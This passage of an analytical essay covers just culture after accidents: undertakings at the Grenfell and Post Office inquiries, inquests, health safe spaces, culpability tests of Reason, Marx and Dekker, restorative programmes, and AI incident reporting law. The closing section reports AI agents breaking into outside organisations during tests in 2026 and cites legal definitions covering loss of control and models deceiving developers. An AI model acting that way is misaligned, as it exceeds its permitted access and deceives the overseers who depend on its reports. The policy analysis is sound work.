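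Refusing an undertaking can also limit the evidence an inquiry obtains, although perhaps by less than witnesses' lawyers suggest. Gareth Jenkins, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about the Post Office's Horizon computer system in prosecutions of sub-postmasters, many of whom were wrongly convicted. In November 2022 the chair of the Horizon inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, declined to ask for an undertaking for him. Jenkins then answered only 19 of the inquiry's first 56 questions.

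By June 2023 Jenkins had submitted a second statement which, he said, answered the other 37. Williams refused him again that October, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *In the matter of an undertaking from the Attorney General*, and Jenkins gave four days of oral evidence in 2024. He is only one witness, and nobody can tell how much franker he would have been with protection. But his case supports Apps's view that witnesses would be reluctant to refuse many questions, because they would lose the chance to explain themselves and would sound guilty.

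Williams asked whether the inquiry could do its job without the undertaking, and decided that documents and other witnesses would supply most of what Jenkins knew. ICAO's balancing test also depends on necessity, but having unique evidence makes a witness more likely to lose protection under that test and more likely to receive it under Williams's. Williams's test fits the argument for candour much better.

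### What families have said about protected testimony

Grenfell families disagreed about the undertaking. Michael Mansfield QC, who represented one group, called the witnesses' demand "abhorrent", according to The Independent, and accused them of trying to dictate the terms on which they would help. Stephanie Barwise QC, who represented another group, said the late timing bore "all the hallmarks of sabotage", but her clients were neutral on the request itself because they held different views.

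The survivors' group Grenfell United wanted both the truth and prosecutions. It says in the BBC's *Grenfell Tower fire* that its members took part in the inquiry so that there would never be another Grenfell, but that finding out what happened "must not come at the expense of justice". The undertaking did not cover the inquiry's first phase, and the head of the firefighters' union thought that firefighters who had testified then would be appalled.

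The Post Office's victims were similarly divided in 2023 over an undertaking for Jenkins. Two groups of sub-postmasters opposed it. Members of a third could not agree, so their lawyers only described its advantages and disadvantages. Williams noted a strong feeling among sub-postmasters that nothing should impede a criminal case, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair gives decision on witness request for undertaking from Attorney General*.

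Families mostly feared losing a prosecution, and they resented seeing witnesses bargain with an inquiry meant to hold them to account. Few of these objections were to witnesses speaking freely. A government could reduce the resentment by settling the terms of any undertaking when it sets up an inquiry, before witnesses can threaten to stay silent. It would also have to explain the terms clearly. Apps notes that the BBC and The Times wrongly described the Grenfell request as a bid for immunity from prosecution, which led many people to call the inquiry a cover-up.

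### What an inquest adds

An inquest examines how a particular person died, which a technical report may cover only briefly. The van driver's family might want to know whether he died at once, whether rescuers could have saved him and whether he had any warning. Relatives are "interested persons", so they can question witnesses themselves or through a lawyer. Witnesses may refuse to give self-incriminating answers, as they may at an inquiry.

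Inquests are usually quicker than inquiries. Coroners should finish within a year or explain the delay to the Chief Coroner, according to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*. Most of the 69 inquiries that governments launched between 1990 and 2017 took about two years, and the longest took more than 13.

An inquest can also reach a conclusion that a criminal trial did not, because its standard of proof is lower. In December 2022 the coroner for the Shoreham air show deaths concluded that all eleven men had been unlawfully killed, although a jury had acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019. Some families may see such a conclusion as justice, but a pilot whom a jury has cleared would find it hard to distinguish from blame.

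An inquest repeats the work of a safety investigation when the coroner tries to establish the technical cause again, which the High Court discouraged in its Norfolk and Shoreham rulings. It can also repeat the work of a public inquiry. A coroner can suspend an inquest while an inquiry examines the death, and the Grenfell inquiry reserved its last block of hearings partly to establish how each victim died.

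### The health "safe space" and the duty of candour

England's health service has borrowed the aviation model. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients without assigning blame. Under the Act's "safe space" provisions, it is generally an offence to disclose material that HSSIB holds from an investigation. HSSIB can disclose what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing safety risk, and the High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to investigations and to patient safety. Unlike AAIB reports, HSSIB reports are inadmissible in civil claims unless the High Court allows their use.

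Hospitals also owe patients a duty of candour. Since 2014, an NHS trust has had to tell a patient, or the family if the patient has died, about an incident that caused at least moderate harm. The trust must give a true account of everything it knows so far, apologise, describe any further enquiries and put all this in writing.

In principle, the safe space and the duty of candour are compatible because the first protects HSSIB's records and the second covers what the hospital knows. If a worker mislabels a blood sample and the patient receives the wrong blood, the hospital must tell the patient. It need not, and cannot, pass on what the worker told HSSIB. If the hospital's own audit shows that staff routinely label samples away from the bedside, it must tell the patient that too.

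A worker who speaks frankly to her manager gives the hospital information it has to disclose, so she has a reason to wait and explain herself to HSSIB instead. Most staff don't have that option, because HSSIB investigates relatively few incidents. Hospitals could make staff less reluctant to speak to managers by telling families about a local habit without identifying who described it.

The government nearly transferred HSSIB's functions to the Care Quality Commission, a regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. A 2025 review of patient safety recommended the transfer, and the government put it into its Health Bill. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that patient safety managers doubted whether staff would still trust the safe space, even if the law protecting it stayed the same. In 1975,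 American pilots had similar doubts about sending reports to the FAA.

Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), updated on 22 October, confirms that the legislation would preserve HSSIB's current status. The bill was still before the House of Lords then.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would extend the duty of candour well beyond hospitals. It is named after the Sheffield football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. An independent inquiry in 2012 found that police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The duty would apply even when candour could damage an official's reputation, and the intelligence services would have a secure process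 for sensitive information.

The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, and Lawless expected the Lords to approve it within weeks, but they had not done so by early December. ExecProsec's campaign page *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law* objects that members of Parliament would be exempt from the duty and from a new offence of misleading the public, and lists a vote on the exemption for 7 December. A mother whose son died at Hillsborough was "over the moon" about the bill, according to the Morning Star's *Campaigner ‘over the moon’ as Hillsborough Law returns to Commons* (2026).

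A duty of candour addresses deliberate concealment, while a protected interview addresses silence caused by fear. At Hillsborough, a police force concealed what it knew, and promising its officers confidentiality would not have made it honest. In the runway case, the controller might stay silent because she is afraid, and a threat of prosecution for lack of candour would add to her fear. Legislators could reduce that fear by placing the heavier duty on organisations and senior officials.

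### What to tell a family early

Bereaved families will want answers long before the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) publishes its report. Regulation 996/2010 allows investigators to give them factual observations and news of progress, provided this does not compromise the investigation. Families must receive this information before the public does. To decide what is safe to share, investigators can ask whether they could have learned a fact without any witness's account. If so, sharing it does not penalise anyone for talking.

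| The family's question | Where the answer comes from | What investigators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tower know the van was there? | Radio recording | Describe the exchange within days, without playing the recording |
| Was the marker on the display? | The display's computer log | Tell them once technicians have checked the log |
| Why was it off? | Interviews with controllers | Wait until logs show how common this was, then describe the habit without attributing it to anyone |
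| Did managers know? | Emails and audits | Tell them after checking with police and hearing the managers' response |
| What did the controller say? | Her interview | Decline, and explain why |
| Will anyone face charges? | The prosecutor | Ask the prosecutor to give the family a date for a decision |

Police may ask investigators to delay telling the family some of these facts, for example if a suspect has not yet given an account of them. Investigators can agree to a short delay with a fixed end, but an open-ended delay could leave the family waiting for years, as families did after the Grenfell Tower fire.

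Even the recorded facts will identify the controller, since everyone at the airport knows who was on duty. Investigators should therefore tell her beforehand what the family will hear, and that it came from the recordings, not her interview. They should also tell the family that the AAIB is withholding interviews and that the police can question the same witnesses. Otherwise, relatives who later discover that an interview exists may reasonably suspect a cover-up.

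## Judging an individual's conduct: culpability tests and Dekker's objections

The controller's employer has to decide what to do about her long before a court could rule on her conduct. The rules that protect people who report do not cover gross negligence or recklessness, so somebody has to judge whether her conduct was that bad. Many employers use written tests based on the work of James Reason and David Marx. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that such tests leave out the most important choice, which is who applies them.

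### Reason's decision tree

Reason published his decision tree in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He meant employers to run each unsafe act through it separately, because an accident usually involves several. The Global Aviation Information Network reproduces the questions in this order:

1. **Did the person intend both the act and its consequences?** If so, this is sabotage or something like it, and the police will probably deal with it.
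2. **Had the person taken alcohol or drugs?** If so, a medical reason reduces the blame but does not remove it.
3. **Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure?** If so, the employer checks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a sound procedure is a possible reckless violation. Breaking an unsound one is a "system-induced" violation, meaning that working conditions led to it.
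4. **Could a similar person have made the same error?** This is the substitution test. If the answer is no, and poor training, poor selection or inexperience does not explain the error, it may be negligent.
5. **Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?** Someone who passes the substitution test is blameless either way, but a history suggests a need for training or counselling.

The controller's two mistakes take different routes through the tree. When she cleared the airliner, she was sober, meant no harm and had forgotten the van, so she was not knowingly breaking a rule. Another controller could easily have forgotten it after a phone call, with no marker on the display. If her record is clean, the mistake counts as a blameless error.

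The test reaches a result on the missing marker at the third question, because the controller knew the rule. That result depends on whether the rule was "workable". Controllers could display the marker only by giving up part of their screen. A manager who had approved the display might call the rule workable, which would make the controller a possible reckless violator. A colleague might call it unworkable and blame the system.

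The substitution test is on the other branch of the tree, so her employer never applies it to the marker. The whole tower had the same habit, but that makes no difference in the diagram. The Network's written explanation partly fills this gap by adding a question about whether the behaviour had become part of "local working practices".

### The substitution test and its blind spot

The substitution test replaces the person with someone equally motivated, competent and qualified. In one version, the employer asks a colleague with comparable experience whether they would have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. Those judging the case then ask themselves whether they could be sure they would not make the same kind of mistake. If both answers are "probably not", blame is inappropriate.

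Comparing the controller with people who actually do the job guards against judging her by a manual that nobody follows. But if a whole tower has a dangerous habit, everyone in it passes the test. Her colleagues also have a personal reason to excuse her, because they leave the marker off too. An employer could consult controllers from another airport, but they may not understand the problem with the display.

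Knowing how an event ended can also distort the answers. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* (2025) lists this among the barriers to just culture, along with disagreement between professions about what behaviour is acceptable. An employer can reduce the distortion by describing the foggy morning only up to the take-off clearance.

In 2001 Reason and his colleague Alan Hobbs added a foresight test, which comes before the substitution test. The question is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a safety-critical error more likely. Their examples include working while exhausted after a double shift and using equipment known to be substandard. If an average controller would realise that working without a reminder makes it easier to forget a van, the controller's choice about the marker could make her later slip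 culpable, though the substitution test might still excuse her.

### Marx's three disciplinary policies

Marx approached the problem as an engineer and lawyer. According to PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he later ran a risk management firm and promoted just culture in American hospitals. His 2001 primer compares three kinds of disciplinary policy.

**Judging by outcome** means that worse harm brings a heavier penalty. Marx describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors. The type of error, the way the nurse gave the drug and the class of drug together added between 4 and 17 points. The outcome added 5 points for no harm, 25 for severe injury and 70 for death. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed for gross negligence. A single fatal error scored at least 74 points and so always crossed that threshold, while a single non-fatal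 error scored at most 42. Marx objects that a drunk nurse who harmed nobody would keep her job, but a careful nurse whose patient died could lose hers.

Under a rule-based test, the employer punishes people who break rules, or in milder versions only those who do so knowingly. The policy is easy to explain and still has supporters. In Eurocontrol's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), Adrian Cojoc of the Romanian air traffic company ROMATSA calls it a founding principle that people should be accountable if they knowingly violate safety procedures. Marx points out that some violations are sensible, because following rules written for ordinary cases can harm a patient in an unusual one. A resentful employee can also do damage by following a bad procedure to the letter.

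An employer can judge culpability by whether the person knew about the danger. Marx recommends punishing recklessness, because the threat of punishment can influence someone who chooses to take a risk. He found that most companies set the threshold for punishment lower, at negligence, so they could punish people who had not noticed the danger.

A case from Marx's primer shows why he prefers to judge by risk. A laboratory technologist needed a second person to check a unit of blood before she issued it. The only person available was a supervisor she disliked, so she skipped the check and forged an absent colleague's initials. The blood was the right unit and nobody came to harm. A policy based on outcome would treat her leniently. A policy based on rules would group her with the hospital worker who labelled blood away from the bedside, and only a policy based on risk would distinguish between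 them.

Real policies often mix these approaches. Under one American airline's 1996 policy, an employee whose error of judgement led to a mishap lost five days' pay, even after reporting it within ten minutes, and lost their job after a second mishap. A negligent employee lost their job after the first. Another airline promised not to blame staff who reported mishaps, even when they had broken operating procedures. Its only exceptions were intentional harm, recklessness and failure to report.

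### One controller, eight verdicts

Many health services now use a simpler scheme that replaces negligence with "at-risk behaviour", meaning unsafe shortcuts that people drift into because they underestimate the danger or have grown used to it. According to *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* (2025), the usual responses are to redesign the system after an error, coach people for at-risk behaviour, and consider discipline for recklessness. The table applies this scheme and the older tests to the controller, assuming that she saw no serious danger in leaving the marker off.

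| Test or policy | The wrong clearance | The missing marker |
|---|---|---|
| Reason's tree | Blameless error | System-induced or possibly reckless, depending on whether the rule was workable |
| Substitution test alone | Not culpable | Not culpable, because her colleagues did the same |
| Foresight test | Possibly culpable, if controllers would know that working without the marker made it likelier | Considered as the behaviour that led to the clearance |
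| Discipline by outcome | Mild for a strained shoulder, severe if the driver had died | The same |
| Discipline for knowing violations | None | Yes |
| Discipline for negligence | Yes | Possible, if she should have seen the danger |
| Discipline for recklessness | None | None |
| Error, at-risk or reckless | Redesign the display | Coach her, and presumably the rest of the tower |

The tests mostly give the same result for the clearance but different results for the marker. A controller who cannot predict how her employer will classify a shared habit has a reason not to mention it.

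Some of the disagreement disappears if the employer also examines its managers. Hudson's 2004 version of Reason's tree, developed for the oil company Shell, sets out separate responses for workers, supervisors and managers. Where breaking a rule has become routine, Hudson recommends coaching people at every level for condoning the habit, and checking whether the rule is necessary. The manager who knew about the unused marker and did nothing would then have to answer for it alongside the controller.

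### Where the 10 per cent figure comes from

In his foreword for the Global Aviation Information Network, Reason writes that organisations judge as culpable only around 10 per cent of the actions that contribute to bad events. He concludes that staff could, in principle, report the large majority of unsafe acts without fear of sanction.

The figure has little published support. Reason attributes it to "general indications" from "a number of aviation organisations", which he does not name. He does not say how many events or actions were judged, who judged them, or by what test. The organisations had already begun to negotiate which conduct to treat as blameworthy, so the figure reflects how often they chose to blame people and could be higher elsewhere.

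Even if the 10 per cent figure for culpable actions is accurate, the share of events that involve at least one culpable action could be higher. If five actions contributed to an event and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of counting as culpable, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Someone deciding whether to report an event could reasonably worry more about this chance than about the 10 per cent figure.

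### Dekker's question: who draws the line?

In *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2009), Dekker objects that people construct culpability after the event, when they choose how to describe what happened. In his view, it is not a feature of the act that an investigator can discover.

Dekker first objects that each question in the tests calls for another judgement. To decide whether someone "knowingly violated" a procedure, an employer must first decide whether the procedure suited the work. Staff routinely adapt written rules to get through a shift, and calling this a violation assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. Legal definitions of negligence have the same problem, because phrases such as "reasonable care" and "normal standard" leave whoever applies them to decide what is reasonable or normal.

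Dekker then argues that people can give several truthful accounts of the same event. A British heart surgeon moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations. A professional college found serious deficiencies in his work, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker points out that one could equally respond to the deaths by asking how hospitals prepare doctors from abroad, how often anyone tests surgeons' skills, or why this surgeon had only medical students to assist him.

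Each account leads to a different remedy. The state punishes the surgeon if the deaths are treated as a crime, whereas he receives training if they are treated as a training problem. Whoever chooses the account therefore strongly influences what changes afterwards. Dekker concludes that organisations should spend less effort on defining the line and more on agreeing who draws it.

He applies this to prosecution first. A European directive of 2003 told states not to bring proceedings against people who reported incidents, except in cases of gross negligence. But the state's own courts decide what counts as gross negligence, so the promise depends on the institution it was supposed to restrain. Dekker considers three alternatives:

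- A judge of instruction could review a prosecutor's case before it proceeds, and weigh the interests of the industry as well.
- A prosecutor based in the aviation regulator would understand the work, but the regulator might want to blame a pilot for something it had overlooked.
- A professional disciplinary board would have expert members, but it might sacrifice a colleague to keep outsiders away.

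Dekker recommends that, within an organisation, a safety department separate from the managers of the person involved handle incidents, and that colleagues who do the same work help decide what happens to that person. He also wants employers to tell staff in advance what will follow an incident and whom they must speak to. Staff can then plan around the procedure even when they cannot predict its result.

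### How far people agree about fault

*Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish experiment that measured how much judgements of the same act vary. The participants were 318 health professionals and managers and 131 journalists, patient representatives and other public figures. They watched short animated films of incidents in hospitals, clinics and nursing homes. Each person received definitions of honest error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness and then, before any discussion, classified what the characters did.

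The answers matched the researchers' own classification 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three categories. Agreement was highest for reckless acts, at 67.4 per cent, and lowest for at-risk behaviour, at 46.0 per cent. People disagreed about skipped checks, among other acts. They mostly classified a failure to verify a prescribed treatment as at-risk behaviour, but failure to check a patient's identity was among the acts they most often called reckless.

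The study supports Dekker's claim that written definitions do not settle cases, but it probably exaggerates everyday disagreement because the researchers chose behaviour near the boundaries. Their reference classification was a consensus reached after pilot sessions with 60 professionals, so a different answer does not prove that anyone was wrong. None of the films showed a death, and the judgements would probably have been harsher if they had.

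A panel can make decisions to punish recklessness more reliable, but it does not help much with at-risk habits like the unused marker. If three people judged each act independently and matched the reference as often as the Spanish participants did, at least two of them would match it about 75 per cent of the time for a reckless act, which is better than one person alone. For at-risk behaviour they would do so only 44 per cent of the time, slightly worse than one person. An employer could avoid the dispute over such habits by giving everyone the same response, whatever label the panel prefers.

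### From punishment to repair

Sidney Dekker's focus has shifted over time. He published a paper on human error as a crime in 2003, and the first edition of his book *Just Culture*, in 2007, dealt largely with prosecution. The second edition, in 2012, paid more attention to how organisations create justice after an incident and care for the staff involved. The third, in 2016, contrasted a "retributive" just culture, based on rules and penalties, with a restorative one, and the subtitle changed from *Balancing Safety and Accountability* to *Restoring Trust and Accountability in Your Organization*.

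The later work builds on a distinction that the 2009 paper takes from the ethicist Virginia Sharpe. Backward-looking accountability means finding out who did wrong and punishing them. Forward-looking accountability means deciding what to do about a problem and who is responsible for doing it. Someone can be accountable in the second sense without having been at fault. For example, a manager who can order a new display has a duty to do so, whether or not anyone blames her for the old one.

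Dekker also uses "account" in its older sense of a story. He argues that blaming people can make them less accountable, because they tell fewer of these stories. In one of his examples, an anaesthetist reached into a drawer for a drug to reverse a patient's paralysis and picked up more of the paralysing drug instead. The two vials lay side by side and had the same yellow labels and caps. The patient was unharmed. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and that none had spoken out.

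A restorative response involves asking who was hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need. Sidney Dekker's *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024) covers patients or passengers, the practitioners involved, the organisation and the wider community. It calls the practitioners "second victims", a common but disputed term for staff whom an incident has harmed psychologically. The near-collision might produce answers like these:

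| Who was hurt? | What might they need? | Who could provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The flight attendant | Treatment, compensation and an explanation | Her airline and the controller's employer |
| The van driver | To know why an aircraft was coming, and what will change | Airport and tower managers, with the controller if both agree to meet |
| The controller | Support, and a clear account of what happens next | Her manager and trained colleagues |
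| The other controllers | A usable display, and a safe way to describe the old habit | The managers who control the equipment and the rules |

This gives managers much more to do than any of the culpability tests does. It also gives the controller obligations, such as explaining the habit to the people redesigning the display. None of these obligations depends on whether her conduct was an error, at-risk behavior or recklessness.

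### Objections and replies

Dekker's account of culpability seems to make fault a matter of opinion. If nothing about an act makes it culpable, an employer has no firmer basis for condemning the technologist who forged a signature than for condemning the controller, and no one could say that a court had convicted an innocent nurse by mistake. Dekker replies that people can make such judgements and need to, but he objects to guidance that presents them as facts about the act.

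That reply makes the claim easier to defend but more modest. People make a judgement, but evidence can still support or undermine it. A display log can prove that the marker was off, and the forged initials prove that the technologist knew about the check. The higher agreement about recklessness in the Spanish study also suggests some acts are easier to classify than others. Dekker himself needs a standard to call some accounts more constructive than others, and he seems to use their effect on safety. An employer can accept his point about power and still think some answers are better than others.

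Reckless people pose a more practical problem, because a meeting about needs and obligations may do little to stop someone who knowingly endangers others and intends to continue. Dekker replies that removing blame does not remove responsibility. Skilled work always leaves people some room to make their own decisions, and he argues that they are responsible for those decisions. He thinks they accept this responsibility more readily when they have a say in their working conditions than when they are afraid. He also notes that professional boards can withdraw a licence.

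But in 2009 he advised employers to abolish financial and professional penalties after an incident, including suspension, and he stated no exception for recklessness. An employer could hardly follow that advice with the technologist unless it was confident she would not do it again. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose work on shame and reintegration influenced the restorative approach, proposed a sequence that deals with this better, in which regulators start with persuasion and restorative meetings, then move to penalties and finally removal if those fail.

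The older tests do not automatically punish repeated mistakes. In Reason's tree, a history of unsafe acts can lead to training or counselling. Marx distinguishes two causes. The task may make errors likely, as driving would if the pedals were in a different order in each car, or the person may be distracted by a crisis at home or shaken by an earlier mistake. He recommends retraining, support or a different job. An employer can therefore remove a controller who keeps forgetting vehicles without deciding that she is to blame, although to her this may feel little different from being blamed.

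Restorative meetings also bring together people with unequal power. The controller would describe her mistake in front of managers who decide on her promotion. An injured patient might face several doctors and a hospital lawyer. Either could feel pressure to apologise or forgive. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) summarises Dekker's main response, which is that power already shapes punitive processes. A person's position in the hierarchy helps determine whether they see a punitive response as just. This is a fair criticism of disciplinary hearings, but it does not show that restorative meetings are any more equal.

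Supporters of the restorative approach recognise that it depends on certain conditions. Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative just culture*, group these under the quality of leadership, attention from the public, media or regulators, and the involvement of the second victim. *Restorative initiatives* (2025) describes how New Zealand has tried to avoid marginalising some groups by designing its approach with the people affected. Wailling and colleagues (2022), in *Humanizing harm*, drew on the country's restorative response to surgical mesh injuries and concluded that researchers still need to identify what makes such efforts succeed.

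An employer can easily provide some safeguards, such as using a facilitator from outside the person's line of management, letting everyone bring a representative, and allowing anyone to refuse without penalty. It also has to be honest that the law protecting the controller's interview with safety investigators does not cover what she says at a meeting with her employer. In England, police could seek the employer's notes, and the flight attendant's lawyers might obtain them too, so a frank apology could harm her more than a frank safety interview.

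### Mersey Care: fewer suspensions and an uncertain saving

The best-known example of a restorative just culture is Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust that provides mental health and community care in and around Liverpool. It had an unusually high number of disciplinary cases in 2014 and at first tried to process them faster. From 2016 it replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved. It also removed judgemental language from its policies, improved support for staff and stopped suspending people unless there was evidence of a threat.

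Kaur and colleagues compared the trust's records from before and after the change, with no comparison group. They also visited the trust for nine days and interviewed the chief executive, directors, heads of department and a staff representative, but did not interview front-line staff directly.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units | 66 | 37 |
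| Staff requests for face-to-face counselling, yearly average | 283 | 378 |
| Salary costs, adjusted for inflation and acquisitions, yearly average | £157 million | £148 million |

Reports of adverse events also rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. The researchers took this as a sign of greater trust, but they assumed that the number of incidents had stayed about the same.

The fall in disciplinary cases is real but is weak evidence of effects, because the trust had decided to suspend fewer people. The paper does not report whether staff whom the trust would once have suspended went on to harm patients, which would be more informative. Staff turnover also fell, but the fall was visible from early 2015, and the trust was also taking part in a national programme to retain staff.

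The financial estimate is much weaker. Kaur and colleagues estimated the saving in salaries at £4 million a year and added about £1 million in legal and termination costs. They assumed that the new approach had caused half of this total, or £2.5 million. They call this share conservative, but nothing in the data supports it over a much smaller or larger one.

The salary figures are also hard to interpret. The two yearly averages differ by £9 million, and the paper does not explain clearly how this becomes £4 million a year. Most of the difference comes from 2016/17, when salary costs fell from £157 million to £143 million. They rose to £154 million the year after. The researchers could trace only about £110,000 to lower sickness costs and £50,000 a year to fewer paid suspensions.

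The authors were not independent of the result. Dekker was one of them, and two others, Joe Rafferty and Amanda Oates, were the trust's chief executive and director of workforce, and were also among the people interviewed. NHS England (2021) describes the trust as working with Dekker on a study "highlighting the economic case", which suggests that they expected a favourable answer. The paper does state that the researchers had no part in putting the new approach into practice.

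Northumbria University has since reported larger changes at Mersey Care, with 85 per cent fewer disciplinary investigations and 95 per cent fewer suspensions while the workforce grew by 135 per cent. The university runs courses on restorative just culture jointly with the trust, and one of the study's authors worked there. These figures show that a large employer can almost stop suspending people and continue to operate, but they are not evidence that patients are safer.

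### The Gold Coast: better reviews of different incidents

A mental health service for about 600,000 people on Australia's Gold Coast introduced a restorative approach in November 2018. The service had mainly reviewed suspected suicides. The new framework included support for staff and conversations with families, and it brought members of the treating team into reviews instead of leaving the reviews to outsiders.

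Turner, Sveticic and colleagues (2022), in *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion…*, compared staff surveys from before and after the change. About half the workforce answered each time, 297 people in 2017 and 315 in 2019. They also compared the recommendations from 39 reviews in the two years before the change with those from 19 reviews in the year after.

| Measure | Before | After |
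|---|---|---|
| Staff afraid of disciplinary action after an incident | 34.9% | 27.3% |
| Staff who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly | 25.3% | 40.3% |
| Staff who felt blamed when involved in an incident | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Recommendations per review | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Recommendations with a plan to check that someone had carried them out | 64.8% | 96.0% |
| Recommendations that auditors rated weak | 73.2% | 61.3% |

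The rise in trust is the clearest result in the survey, and the fall in the share who felt blamed is less certain. The paper reports the fall as statistically significant, but a simple comparison of the two percentages would not be significant with samples of this size. The reported test may have compared average scores instead.

The comparison of reviews has a more serious problem, because the types of incident reviewed also changed. Before November 2018, every reviewed incident involved death or permanent harm, and 87 per cent were suicides. Afterwards, fewer than half involved such harm, and 42 per cent were suicides. A review of a near miss may produce more practical recommendations than a review of a suicide, whatever approach the reviewers take. Turner and colleagues reasonably count the wider range of incidents as an achievement, but they could have compared the suicides separately.

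Reviewers recorded asking patients or carers for input in 11 of the 19 cases, and all those they asked agreed to contribute. The authors acknowledge that the study did not measure what families thought of the process. This is a large gap for an approach that begins with who was hurt, and it leaves the objection about unequal power untested.

Twelve of the thirteen authors listed the service among their affiliations, and the thirteenth was Dekker. They declared no conflicts of interest. People who run a service have the best access to its records, but these authors also chose the measures and had reason to want their reform to succeed. Auditors rated the recommendations less favourably than the review teams had, although it is unclear whether the auditors were independent of the service.

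### What studies have yet to measure

Later research has not filled the main gap. *Just culture in healthcare settings* (McKay, Innes and Hope, 2025) reviewed 23 empirical studies of just culture and its restorative version. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 quantitative studies, published since 2021, of how health organisations treat staff after an incident. Supportive and non-punitive responses were generally associated with less distress and better recovery. Most of the studies surveyed staff only once and relied on their own accounts, so the association may exist because distressed staff rated their employers more harshly.

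Forty of the 44 studies measured distress or recovery. Only one measured whether staff disclosed incidents to patients, and none followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents or spoke up more often. There is therefore much better evidence that kinder treatment helps staff than that it produces more information about safety.

Health services are adopting the restorative approach anyway. *Restorative just and learning culture* (Murray, Galli and colleagues, 2026), presented at an Australian conference in April 2026, describes it as a way to transform how health systems respond to suicide. A service that adopts it could collect the missing evidence at little extra cost. Marx describes a sequence in which staff first report broken equipment, then other people's mistakes, then their own errors and finally their own deliberate violations. A hospital could count the reports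 in each group every month, starting a year before the change, and compare them with reports from wards that have not yet changed. If the restorative approach makes people more candid, the clearest sign would be more reports from staff admitting they knowingly skipped a check.

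## Applying the separation to AI incidents

No country has a body like the AAIB or the NTSB with legal powers to investigate AI incidents solely to prevent a repeat, though developers have some duties to report them. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools) caused serious incidents by breaking into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, disclosed several of these incidents themselves. By mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had sent both companies subpoenas. By December the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations.

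### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office. The office, which is part of the European Commission, began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm.

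Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report to national authorities instead. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later, so this duty has little practical effect yet.

California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the events that count as a "critical safety incident", including loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

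In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how officials would enforce this. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the legal basis of the demand remains unclear.

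| | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Bar on using a report against the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | None |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | The same | None |
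| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law | None |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Modelled on California's | None |
| White House demand | Immediately | Officials are still designing the process | No promise; officials expect openness with the public | None; companies must cooperate with law enforcement |

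US rules have barred the use of pilots' reports against them since 1979, but AI developers have no similar protection. California's attorney general can pass incident reports to other agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) and also enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (O'Melveny). The exemption from public records law therefore keeps reports from journalists and competitors, but not from the official most likely to sue the developer. The statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) requires officials to consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they share a report, but not whether developers will report less in future.

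California's definition also leaves out most near misses. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation of what developers report.

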